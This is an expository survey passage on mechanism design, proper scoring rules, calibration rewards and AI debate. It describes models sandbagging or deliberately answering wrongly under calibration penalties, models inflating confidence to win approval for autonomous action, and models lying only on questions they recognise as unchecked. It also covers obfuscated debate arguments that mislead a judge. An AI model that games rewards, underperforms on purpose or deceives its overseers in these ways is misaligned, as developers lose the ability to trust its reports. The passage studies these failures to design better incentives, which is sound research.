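Taking more samples shrinks the gain from lying but doesn't eliminate it. Dughmi and colleagues instead deliberately randomize the choice, selecting each option with probability proportional to *e*^(λ*v*), where *v* is its true average value. A large λ puts most of the probability on the best options. These probabilities exactly maximize the participant's average value plus a small bonus for randomness, so suitable payments can make telling the truth exactly optimal.

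The mechanism can draw from this distribution even when the true averages are unknown. If each option corresponds to a coin that lands heads with probability *v*, the mechanism repeatedly picks a coin at random, flips it, and selects the first one to land heads. With two coins whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, it selects the 0.6 coin exactly three quarters of the time. To get exponential weights, the mechanism flips each coin it picks a random number of times, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and treats the outcome as heads only if every flip lands heads. A refined version keeps the number of flips manageable. Applied to replica-surrogate matching, this technique makes honesty exactly optimal in the Bayesian sense, with an arbitrarily small loss of value.

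### Problems that no conversion can fix

Without a known distribution, the general repair fails even for bidders with a single private number. Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier proved in *On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design* (2011) that any efficient black-box conversion that makes truth a dominant strategy must, for some algorithms, worsen the worst-case guarantee by a factor that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Lavi and Swamy avoid this limit because their method is not a pure black box and uses the linear program and an algorithm that performs well against the fractional optimum. In *Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2011), Huang, Wang and Zhou found another exception for symmetric problems, where any feasible allocation remains feasible if the participants trade places.

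Knowing the distribution isn't always enough either. *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos, 2019) describes a cloud provider with one large client and *n* kinds of virtual machine. The client's value for each kind is private, and the only way to find out which combinations are feasible is to run the provider's opaque algorithm. Lying may benefit the client on rare inputs, and because the number of possible client types grows exponentially with *n*, no feasible number of test runs will find all of these inputs. A conversion can then guarantee that lying never helps only by cutting allocations almost everywhere. The paper proves that any efficient conversion must reduce the average value of some algorithms by a factor on the order of *n*^(1/4), which is about 10 for 10,000 kinds.

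The objective also matters. Gergatsouli and colleagues note that Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier also ruled out a general Bayesian conversion for *makespan*, the time when the last of several machines finishes. *Understanding Incentives* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2013) gives a conversion for any objective, but the designer must supply an algorithm for a different problem, which adds a term for the participants' incentives to the original objective.

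These results concern conversions, so they leave open whether someone could design a good truthful mechanism from scratch. *On the hardness of being truthful* (Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer, 2008) shows that for one problem, no efficient truthful algorithm achieves any reasonable approximation. In this problem, a planner chooses a limited number of public projects, and each citizen has private values for the possible combinations. A talk summary from the Technion's Taub Faculty of Computer Science (2008) describes the problem as easy from a computational or an economic viewpoint alone.

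For combinatorial auctions, the known limits mostly concern VCG-based mechanisms, which must optimize exactly over a fixed range of allocations. In *VC v. VCG*, Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2009) prove that any range that guarantees a good approximation must contain every way of dividing some fairly large subset of the items. If the bidders care only about those items, the mechanism must solve that smaller auction exactly, which is NP-hard.

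Dughmi, Fu and Kleinberg (2009), in *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms*, study bidders whose value for a bundle is the sum of its items' values up to a personal budget. Algorithms that ignore incentives can get arbitrarily close to the best total value. Under a standard complexity assumption, however, no efficient mechanism that optimizes over a fixed range of allocations can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best total for *k* bidders. With ten bidders this is 10 per cent, which the auctioneer could achieve by selling everything as one bundle. Lotteries sometimes help. For identical items, deterministic VCG-based mechanisms can guarantee only half the best total, but the same paper reports that Dobzinski and Dughmi came arbitrarily close to it by cancelling the whole allocation with some probability.

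### Mechanisms that are nearly truthful

Designers can also settle for *approximate truthfulness*, meaning no participant can gain more than a small amount ε by lying. In *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments*, Bei and Huang (2010) convert any algorithm into an approximately truthful mechanism when each participant has only a few possible types. The honesty margin can then be negative, but no lower than −ε. Like Kothari and colleagues' limit, this bound doesn't restrict how much a lie harms others. A bidder who gains 0.01 by lying might deprive someone else of an item worth 1,000.

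A small discount can turn a nearly truthful mechanism into an exactly truthful one. Suppose a seller offers a buyer a menu with an outcome and a price for each type of buyer, and no type gains more than ε by choosing an entry meant for another. The seller cuts every price by a fraction η and lets the buyer choose their favorite entry. A mechanism that makes this choice for the buyer is exactly truthful.

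The seller may lose money if the buyer switches to a cheaper entry. The discount saves the buyer more on expensive entries, so switching to an entry that costs *d* less forfeits a saving of η*d*. Before the discount, the buyer could gain at most ε by switching, so it will now switch only if *d* is at most ε/η. The seller therefore loses at most a fraction η of the price through the discount, plus ε/η through switching. If prices go up to 1 and ε is 0.01, a discount of 10 per cent limits the loss to about 0.2. Reducing the loss to 0.02 requires an ε of 0.0001, because the possible loss shrinks only with the square root of ε.

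With several bidders, a change in one bidder's choice could disrupt the others' incentives. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (2019) therefore combines the discount with replica-surrogate matching. The method subtracts the discounted price from each replica's value for a surrogate, and charges the real bidder that price plus the VCG payment from the matching. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (2020) gives a conversion that also preserves the total value to the participants.

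A designer might also choose to tolerate small gains from lying, as in *Mechanism Design Under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, by Balseiro, Besbes and Castro. The discount argument shows that tolerating gains of up to ε can raise a seller's revenue by at most about 2√ε when there is one buyer and prices are at most 1, because otherwise the discount would produce a truthful mechanism that earns more than the best truthful one.

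The gain may be much smaller. Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be 1 or 2. No exactly truthful mechanism earns more than 1 on average. If ε is 0.01, the seller can charge 1.00 to a buyer who reports 1 and 1.01 to a buyer who reports 2, for an average of 1.005. No mechanism can earn more at this ε if honest buyers never pay more than their value. The gain disappears if a buyer whose value is 2 reports 1 to save 0.01.

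Developers of auctions learned by neural networks usually measure the incentive to lie rather than prove that there is none. The network maps bids to allocations and payments, and its training rewards revenue and penalizes *regret*, the most that a bidder could have gained by misreporting. Developers estimate regret by searching numerically for profitable lies on a sample of bids. The search can miss some lies, so the estimate tends to be too low. A low average regret can also include large individual values. For example, an average of 0.001 is compatible with a gain of 0.1 on one set of bids in every hundred.

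### From auctions to AI training

The auction theorems do not cover AI training, so they can be applied to it only by analogy. VCG payments depend on bidders' reports of their own values, whereas a model's reports in training are about facts in the world, and the developer chooses how to reward them. This difference is fundamental, so the payment formulas don't transfer directly, although some of the techniques might.

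Developers have some advantages over auctioneers. Rewards cost them no money, so they can ignore revenue. Truthfulness in expectation also works better for reinforcement learning, which maximizes average reward, than for people who dislike risk.

They can also run a model judge many times on the same answer, which makes the coin-flipping technique relevant. Suppose a scheme's reward should equal the square of the probability that the judge accepts an answer. If that probability is 0.5, the reward should average 0.25. Estimating the probability from ten runs and squaring the estimate gives 0.275 on average. Running the judge twice and giving a reward of 1 only if it accepts both times gives an average reward of exactly 0.25, although resampling doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors.

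The Bayesian conversions are harder to transfer because they need samples from the true distribution of types. A model's type would include what it knows and how it tends to behave. Developers can sample questions, but they have no population from which to sample a new model's private information, so Bergemann and colleagues give their designer only a subjective belief about the possible types. With a single participant, replica-surrogate matching remains truthful even if that belief is wrong, because the small auction is valid for any set of replicas. The error only lowers the quality of the result. With several participants, the matching relies on predictions of how the others will behave, so a wrong belief can create an incentive to lie. The method would also need an impractical number of surrogates if models' private information has many dimensions.

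Models also optimize imperfectly, so exact truthfulness is less valuable than it looks. The repair makes Ann's auction exactly truthful, but only because she earns the same whatever she reports. Her honesty margin is zero, so training would give a model in her position no incentive to be honest. Bergemann and colleagues construct reward schemes in which the desired behaviour is uniquely optimal. Its margin over each alternative is therefore positive, but is not guaranteed to exceed the optimization error.

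For an imperfectly trained model, a developer may do better to accept a slightly flawed mechanism and add a margin. Suppose a lie gains at most 0.01 on ordinary questions, and the developer mixes in 5 per cent of questions with known answers, on which a lie loses 1. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, lying loses it at least 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.04, per question on average. With an optimization error of 0.01, the model could lie on at most about a quarter of the questions. If it learns to recognize the known-answer questions, it can answer those honestly and lie on the rest.

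## How far from honest is a forecast whose score is nearly the best?

A forecaster that comes within 0.01 of its best possible Brier score may still report a probability 0.1 away from what it believes. The algebra behind this is simple because the forecaster has no opponent, so its reward depends only on its report and the outcome. For the same reason, scoring rules show more exactly than auctions or debate how much dishonesty a given shortfall in reward allows.

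### The price of a false report

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. Its average Brier penalty over the two possible outcomes is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster's report does not affect the last term. The term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, which proves that the score is proper, and it is exactly the amount that misreporting adds to the expected penalty. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.22 instead of 0.21.

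The honesty margin therefore depends on the size of the lie. A report that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected penalty, but one that is off by 0.01 adds only 0.0001. If a trained forecaster's penalty exceeds the minimum by *e* on average over many questions, its reports can be off by *t* or more on at most a fraction *e*/*t*² of them. An *e* of 0.01 allows errors of at least 0.5 on up to one question in 25, or errors of at least 0.2 on up to one in four. To halve the typical error, training must cut *e* to a quarter of its value.

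The *logarithmic score* pays ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Both are negative or zero, so the best possible score is 0. The average is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), whose slope in *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). This is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it, so honesty is again the unique best report. The price of misreporting is

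*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

or about (*q* − *p*)²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) for small errors. At a belief of 0.5 a shortfall of 0.01 allows an error of 0.07, slightly less than under Brier. The difference is much larger near certainty. A forecaster that believes 0.99 and falls short by at most 0.01 must report between about 0.969 and 0.998 under the logarithmic score, while the Brier score lets it report anything from 0.89 to 1. The logarithmic score achieves this with penalties that have no upper limit. Reporting 0.999 for something that fails to happen costs 6.9, and reporting 1 costs infinitely much.

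Fiat, Karlin and colleagues (2018), in *Approaching Utopia*, call a mechanism *c-strongly truthful* if misreporting a belief by *d* lowers the forecaster's expected score by at least (*c*/2)*d*². The Brier score has *c* = 2 and the logarithmic score has *c* = 4. They show that *c* measures how sharply the expected score for honest reporting curves as the forecaster's belief changes. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line when plotted against that belief. The curve for honest reporting touches the line where the report matches the belief, and the gap between them elsewhere is the expected score lost by misreporting.

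Greater curvature requires a wider range of payments. Fiat and colleagues prove that when this range is limited, the quadratic rule, of which the Brier score is a version, is the strongest. Suppose every payment must lie between 0 and 1. The slope of a bet, which is the difference between what it pays in the two outcomes, then lies between −1 and 1. The slope can rise by at most 2 as beliefs go from 0 to 1, so *c* can't exceed 2. The Brier score spreads this rise evenly, so a rule with the same limits can be stricter than Brier about some probabilities only if it is less strict about others.

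A scoring rule that penalizes misreporting well may still give a forecaster little reason to find out the truth. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the bounded rule that most rewards a forecaster for refining its belief. Suppose an event looks like an even bet, and some research would move the forecaster's belief to either 0.4 or 0.6. Under the Brier score, the research improves the average score by 0.01. The improvement is 0.1 under a cruder rule that gives 1 if the outcome falls on the side of 0.5 that the forecaster named and 0 otherwise. But the cruder rule gives the same score for a report of 0.6 as for one of 0.9, so the forecaster has no reason to be honest about its degree of confidence. The Brier score does relatively worse as the expected change in belief gets smaller, though it stays within a constant factor of the best that a designer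 can guarantee without knowing the forecaster's starting belief.

### When confidence itself pays

Suppose training also adds λ*q* to the forecaster's score, which slightly rewards sounding sure. This could easily happen by accident. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings, favour confident-sounding text. The forecaster now maximizes λ*q* − (*q* − *p*)², and its best report is *p* + λ/2. If λ is 0.1, a forecaster whose belief is 0.6 reports 0.65.

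The exaggeration worsens the Brier score by only λ²/4, or 0.0025, so a developer who watches the score will hardly notice it. Lovén and colleagues show that detecting an inflation of Δ by comparing reports with outcomes requires on the order of 1/Δ² observations, unless the reports are close to 0 or 1. Their result implies that, with error rates of 5 per cent, about 2,400 outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 0.05.

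Under the Brier score, a developer who knows λ can easily undo this disturbance. Every report shifts by λ/2, so subtracting that amount recovers the belief unless the report is capped at 1. Under the logarithmic score, the shift is about λ*p*(1 − *p*). With λ = 0.1, that is 0.025 at a belief of 0.5 and 0.009 at 0.9. A developer can also multiply the accuracy score by ten, which cuts the shift to a tenth because the side reward stays the same size.

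Approval is a harder case, because it usually depends on a threshold. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a model that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. The developer scores the report for accuracy and also uses it to decide whether the model may act on its own. In the paper's running example, the developer wants to approve actions with at least a 0.4 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the model on the scale of the Brier score. If the developer approves every report of 0.4 or more, a model whose action has a 0.2 chance of success will report 0.4, because it loses 0.04 in expected accuracy score and gains 0.09 from approval. The model does better with an honest report and no approval only when the true chance is below 0.1.

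The developer can fix the approvals by raising the bar to 0.7. Exaggerating from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the expected score by exactly 0.09, so a model with a chance of success below 0.4 would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain from approval, while one with a chance between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7 and gets approval. Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the *reserve* and prove that it sorts actions perfectly under every strictly proper score, whatever the distribution of success chances. The probability of approval can also rise gradually if it rises steeply enough, which in this example could mean a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at a report of 0.7. However, no rule that sorts perfectly keeps the reports honest, and in this example every belief between 0.4 and 0.7 produces the same report.

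These approvals tolerate imperfect optimization fairly well. If the model's total reward falls short of the best by up to 0.01, the developer can make a wrong decision only when the true chance lies between about 0.384 and 0.417, where mistakes do little harm. The scheme is more sensitive to whether the developer knows how much approval is worth to the model. If it is worth 0.16, the bar of 0.7 lets through every action whose true chance is above 0.3. If it is worth more than 0.36, even a bar of 1 lets through some actions that the developer wants to stop.

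The scheme also works badly for a model that is honest anyway. A model that truthfully reports 0.5 misses the bar, even though the developer would want to approve its action. Further training would then reward it for exaggerating.

### Outcome labels that are sometimes wrong

Scoring rules reward agreement with the recorded outcome, which may differ from the true one. Suppose a random 10 per cent of labels are flipped. An event with probability 0.9 then gets a positive label with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the best report is 0.82. For an event with probability 0.1 the best report is 0.18, and for one with probability 0.5 it is still 0.5. In general, if the flip rate is *r* and the event has probability *p*, the best report is *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*.

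A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse this formula by subtracting 0.1 from the report and dividing by 0.8, which turns 0.82 back into 0.9. The division also magnifies the forecaster's own errors, so when the score falls short by 0.01, the recovered belief can be off by up to 0.125 instead of 0.1.

The alternative is to correct the score before training. For each question, the developer computes the score for the recorded label and the score for the opposite label, multiplies the first by 1.125 and the second by −0.125, and adds the results. If the true outcome is positive, the label is right nine times in ten, so the weight on the score for a negative outcome averages 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, and the weight on the score for a positive outcome averages 1. The forecaster therefore receives, on average, the score it would have received from perfect labels, and honesty is again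 optimal by the same margin as with those labels. The individual rewards vary more, so training may need more examples.

Both corrections depend on a good estimate of the flip rate. If the developer assumes 10 per cent and the true rate is 5 per cent, a belief of 0.9 becomes a forecast of 0.95. The corrections also assume that labelling mistakes are random. A model that can tell which labels are likely to be wrong scores best by predicting the wrong label on those questions, and a correction based on the average rate won't prevent this.

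Label errors in AI training are often lopsided. A program that grades answers by comparing strings will reject a correct answer in unexpected wording but rarely accept a wrong one. If it rejects 10 per cent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is 90 per cent sure of its answer should report 0.81. The developer can recover the model's belief by dividing that report by 0.9, the share of correct answers the program accepts.

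### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is *performative* if publishing it can affect the event it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If a report of *q* causes the event to have probability *f*(*q*), the report is honest if *f*(*q*) = *q*, meaning that it is accurate once people have reacted to it.

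Proper scoring rules no longer make the honest report the best one. The average Brier penalty is now (*q* − *f*(*q*))² + *f*(*q*)(1 − *f*(*q*)), and the forecaster can reduce the last term by moving the event's probability towards 0 or 1. Suppose the event has probability 0.7 when the forecast is 0.7, and each rise of 0.1 in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.03. The honest report of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21. The best report is 0.85, which raises the true probability to 0.745 and has an average penalty of 0.201. It overstates the true probability by 0.105.

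The bank example has three honest forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, each of which matches the probability of a bank run if the newspaper publishes it. Their average Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. An AI choosing among them by Brier score would therefore be indifferent between a probably safe bank and a probable bank run, and would prefer either to the more uncertain 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it lies at the edge of the possible range. They also bound the gap between that forecast and the resulting probability. Let *L* be the most that the true probabilities can move per unit of change in the forecast. Under the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, the gap is at most *L* times the forecast's distance from 0.5. The gap in the example equals this bound, since 0.3 × 0.35 is 0.105. For other scoring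 rules, the bound is *L* times the steepness of the honest payoff curve, divided by its curvature.

A designer can make that bound as small as desired for yes-or-no events by choosing a curve, such as an exponential, whose curvature is much larger than its slope. But the penalty for a small misreport then varies greatly with the probability. To keep the error below 0.01 when *L* is 0.5, the rule in the proof makes a small misreport near 2/3 lower the expected score about 360 times as much as the same misreport near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and they expect a model trained on one to predict much worse at probabilities where the penalty is small. At those probabilities, the honesty margin is far smaller than any realistic optimization error.

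With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 random simulated cases with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. The general bound was usually much looser than this.

How a developer trains the forecaster matters as much as the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem disappears if each update treats the outcomes as fixed and only adjusts the forecast to match them. Any forecast that this process settles on is honest. Reinforcement learning on events that the model's own forecasts affected rewards the model for that influence, but training on past events that it couldn't have affected doesn't.

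In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) consider self-defeating forecasts. Suppose a forecast of many infections leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections, while a forecast of few leads it to do nothing. No single forecast can then be correct, but a pair of forecasts can, one for infections with distancing and one for infections without it. Ordinary scoring rules still generally fail to elicit the correct pair, because the forecaster can influence which policy the government chooses and therefore which forecast is scored.

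One of their solutions is to score only the gap between the forecast *q* and the probability *f*(*q*) that it brings about. This removes the reward for making events more predictable. If two independent outcomes occur under the same forecast, with *y*₁ and *y*₂ equal to 1 or 0, the penalty (*q* − *y*₁)(*q* − *y*₂) averages (*q* − *f*(*q*))². The average penalty is therefore zero for every honest forecast and positive for any other. The method is limited because most events happen only once.

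*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead uses zero-sum competition between several predictors. If a predictor's reward is its own score minus a rival's, making the event more predictable raises both scores equally, so its reward doesn't change.

### Paying for the answer and the confidence together

A language model usually has to produce an answer as well as a probability. Damani and colleagues call their combination of a correctness reward and a Brier penalty *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*, its average reward is

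*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

In short, their theorem is that the best confidence is *p*, which gives the model a score of *p*², so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The formula also shows that the incentive to improve is weak on hard questions. Under RLCR, raising the chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent increases the average reward by only 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent increases the reward by 0.0925. If the developer rewarded correctness alone, either improvement would add 0.05. A model that gives up on a question it had a 10 per cent chance of answering, and honestly reports a confidence of 0, loses only 0.01. A model whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible could therefore be making no effort on questions this hard.

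This margin depends on the weight and form of the penalty. The table gives the average reward of a perfectly calibrated model. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under each scheme.

| Reward | 5% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness only** | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| **Minus half the Brier penalty** | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.375 | 0.855 |
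| **Minus the Brier penalty (RLCR)** | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.810 |
| **Minus twice the Brier penalty** | −0.045 | −0.080 | 0.000 | 0.720 |
| **Minus the logarithmic penalty** | −0.149 | −0.225 | −0.193 | 0.575 |

With the doubled penalty, a model scores higher by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of success is below 50 per cent. With the logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 65 per cent. Both schemes still make honest confidence optimal for any given answer. Halving the Brier penalty nearly quadruples the reward for raising the chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent, but it also halves the loss from misstating confidence.

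Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models exploit such schemes. They trained small open models on mathematics and on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were removed. On the hardest of these questions, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 21 per cent accuracy when rewarded only for correctness, 20 per cent with the RLCR reward, 10 per cent with the doubled Brier penalty and 2 per cent with the full logarithmic penalty. On the easy questions, accuracy under the doubled penalty fell only from 63 to 53 per cent. The model mostly gave up where the theory predicts, sometimes by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

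When correctness earned no reward, the Brier and logarithmic scores reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset. The intermediate schemes had less predictable effects. The doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but cut it to nearly zero on another. A much smaller logarithmic penalty, under which deliberate failure raises the expected reward only when the chance of success is below about 1 in 75, did not reduce accuracy.

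A scheme that never rewards wrong answers can still reward improvement too weakly. Tan and colleagues tested a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores. It gives a calibrated model with probability *p* of being correct an expected reward of *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which for small *p* is about half the reward under RLCR. Honest effort is always optimal under this scheme, yet on the harder mathematics set the model's accuracy on the easiest problems was 33 per cent, compared with 51 per cent under RLCR and 53 per cent under a reward for correctness. The weak reward for improving may explain this, though the experiment doesn't isolate it from other difficulties in training.

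The same paper compares schemes that all give the best score to the same honest report but penalize errors unevenly. Some penalize overstating confidence less than understating it, and others do the reverse. A perfect optimizer would report the same confidence under all of them. The trained models generally erred in the direction that was penalized less, so the penalties for reports away from the optimum influenced what they learned. The exception was a model that often failed to produce answers in the required format.

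### What calibration training has achieved

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each. The model had a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1 per cent. A model trained on correctness alone was 63.0 per cent accurate, and a separate classifier trained to predict whether that model's answers were right had a calibration error of 0.07.

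*Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence. It can be low even if the model's confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 0.62 for every answer would have almost no calibration error here and a Brier penalty of about 0.235. The RLCR model's penalty was 0.21, only slightly better. Lovén and colleagues make the same objection to calibration audits in general, since constant reports pass them but don't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

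A better test of that is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This was 0.69 for the RLCR model and 0.50 for the model trained on correctness alone, which is no better than a coin flip. RLCR therefore taught the model to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but far from perfectly.

The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness alone and 0.40 for the model before either kind of training. For models trained on mathematics, RLCR reduced the error on mathematics problems from 0.26 to 0.10.

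*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. With three answers, raising one answer's chance of being correct from 5 to 10 per cent adds about 0.036 to the expected reward, nearly five times as much as under RLCR, but misstating its confidence lowers the expected reward by only a third as much as under RLCR. On a medical diagnosis dataset, the trained model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, against 0.65 for three separate samples from an RLCR model. Its top choice was right 43 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for the RLCR model.

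Training can also stall when the honesty margin is large. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 5 per cent of answers sampled from three open models came with a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes. Suppose a model's true chance of success is 0.3, but it states 0.95 in 99 per cent of cases and 0.3 in the rest. Stating 0.95 instead of 0.3 lowers its expected score by 0.42 per answer, which is a large margin. But the average training update towards 0.3 is proportional to the product of the two frequencies, so it is about 25 times weaker than if the model used both numbers equally often.

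When Wang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters by RLCR, its calibration error fell, but it did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence mostly moved between a few high values. Between an easier and a harder mathematics benchmark, its accuracy dropped by 39.1 per cent, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7 per cent.

To fix this, they teach the model to use the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were correct and that answer's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 40 per cent were correct, the target is 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong one, so the targets average 0.4 across the 50 answers. They then select examples so that every target value appears equally often, and train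 the model to imitate the reasoning only in the correct answers.

With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error on mathematics was 0.09 instead of 0.14, and its accuracy was slightly higher. The chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On general reasoning questions unlike those in training, the calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.18. The reward function was the same with and without the preparation, so the improvement came from where training started.

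## What happens to debate when neither debater can find the flaw?

A scoring rule needs a recorded outcome, which many questions never produce. Debate instead relies on an opponent to defeat a false answer by exposing the error. But an opponent may know that an answer is false and still be unable to find the false step. Lying then receives almost as much reward as telling the truth, and the honesty margin can fall to one part in 100,000 or less.

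### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. The yes-or-no questions that such a judge can settle alone form the class P. If one debater can show the judge a solution to check, the judge can also settle the questions in NP, such as whether a large puzzle has a solution. Each further reply lets the judge settle questions one level higher in a hierarchy of classes. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

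One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A computer could try every possible game in turn, reusing the same memory, but this would take exponentially long. Two perfect players can settle the question with a single game, and the judge only has to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

The proof uses the standard result that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a game. The answer is yes exactly when Alice can force a win, meaning she has an opening statement, and a response to whatever Bob says at each turn, that lead the judge's program to accept the record. With optimal play, the judge therefore learns the answer from one line of argument out of exponentially many.

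### The step that needs unlimited power

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice claims 26, and says that 15 are below 50 and 11 are above. The second count is one too high, so Bob challenges it. Alice must split that half and defend a count for each part. After about seven rounds she is defending a false claim about a single number, such as "87 is prime", which the judge can check.

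The number of rounds grows slowly with the limit. About 200 rounds are enough for a limit of 2²⁰⁰, and the judge still only adds, subtracts and tests one number. But in each round Bob has to know which of Alice's two counts is false. On a range this size, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could perform. The judge's work is small only because Bob's choice safely discards half of the remaining argument each round, and the proof gives Bob unlimited computing power to make that choice.

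Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and note that real debaters will at best play approximately optimally. They hope that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not intentionally mislead the judge, though they concede that this is "far from a solid argument". In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) also identify the original framework's reliance on unrealistically powerful debaters as a weakness, since its honest strategy may have to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps.

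### An argument with a hidden flaw

An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, even if both know it is there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether a large number is prime.

A calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. If an odd number *x* is prime, dividing 2^(*x*−1) by *x* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller-Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such a number can be far harder, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

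Suppose *x* is the product of two huge primes and Alice claims that it is prime. Any composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides this range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Only one of these ten claims is false. Bob knows from the Miller-Rabin test that *x* is composite, but he can't tell which claim is false. If he picks an interval, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. To keep picking the interval that contains the factor, Bob would have to factor *x*, which neither debater can do and Alice's strategy doesn't require.

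Bob could instead present the Miller-Rabin test with a proof that it works. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, point out that Alice can then copy his complaint by saying that his proof must contain an error she can't locate. Alice's false argument wins if the judge sides with whoever presents an argument in which nobody can find a flaw, but if the judge sides with whoever alleges a hidden flaw, she can defeat Bob's true one. The only difference between the two arguments is that a small fraction of the steps in Alice's would fail a check.

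Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could probably persuade the judge that his proof is much easier to check than the factors are to find, so any error in it would have been found. Obfuscation works when the honest debater can't show that a flaw in the honest argument could be found, which was often the case in Barnes and Christiano's experiments.

### The experiments with human debaters

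The experiments grew out of a 2019 OpenAI project, described by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in *Writeup*, on how non-expert evaluators could get correct answers from experts. People debated physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, in front of paid judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected judges who reasoned carefully but would still find the debate problems hard.

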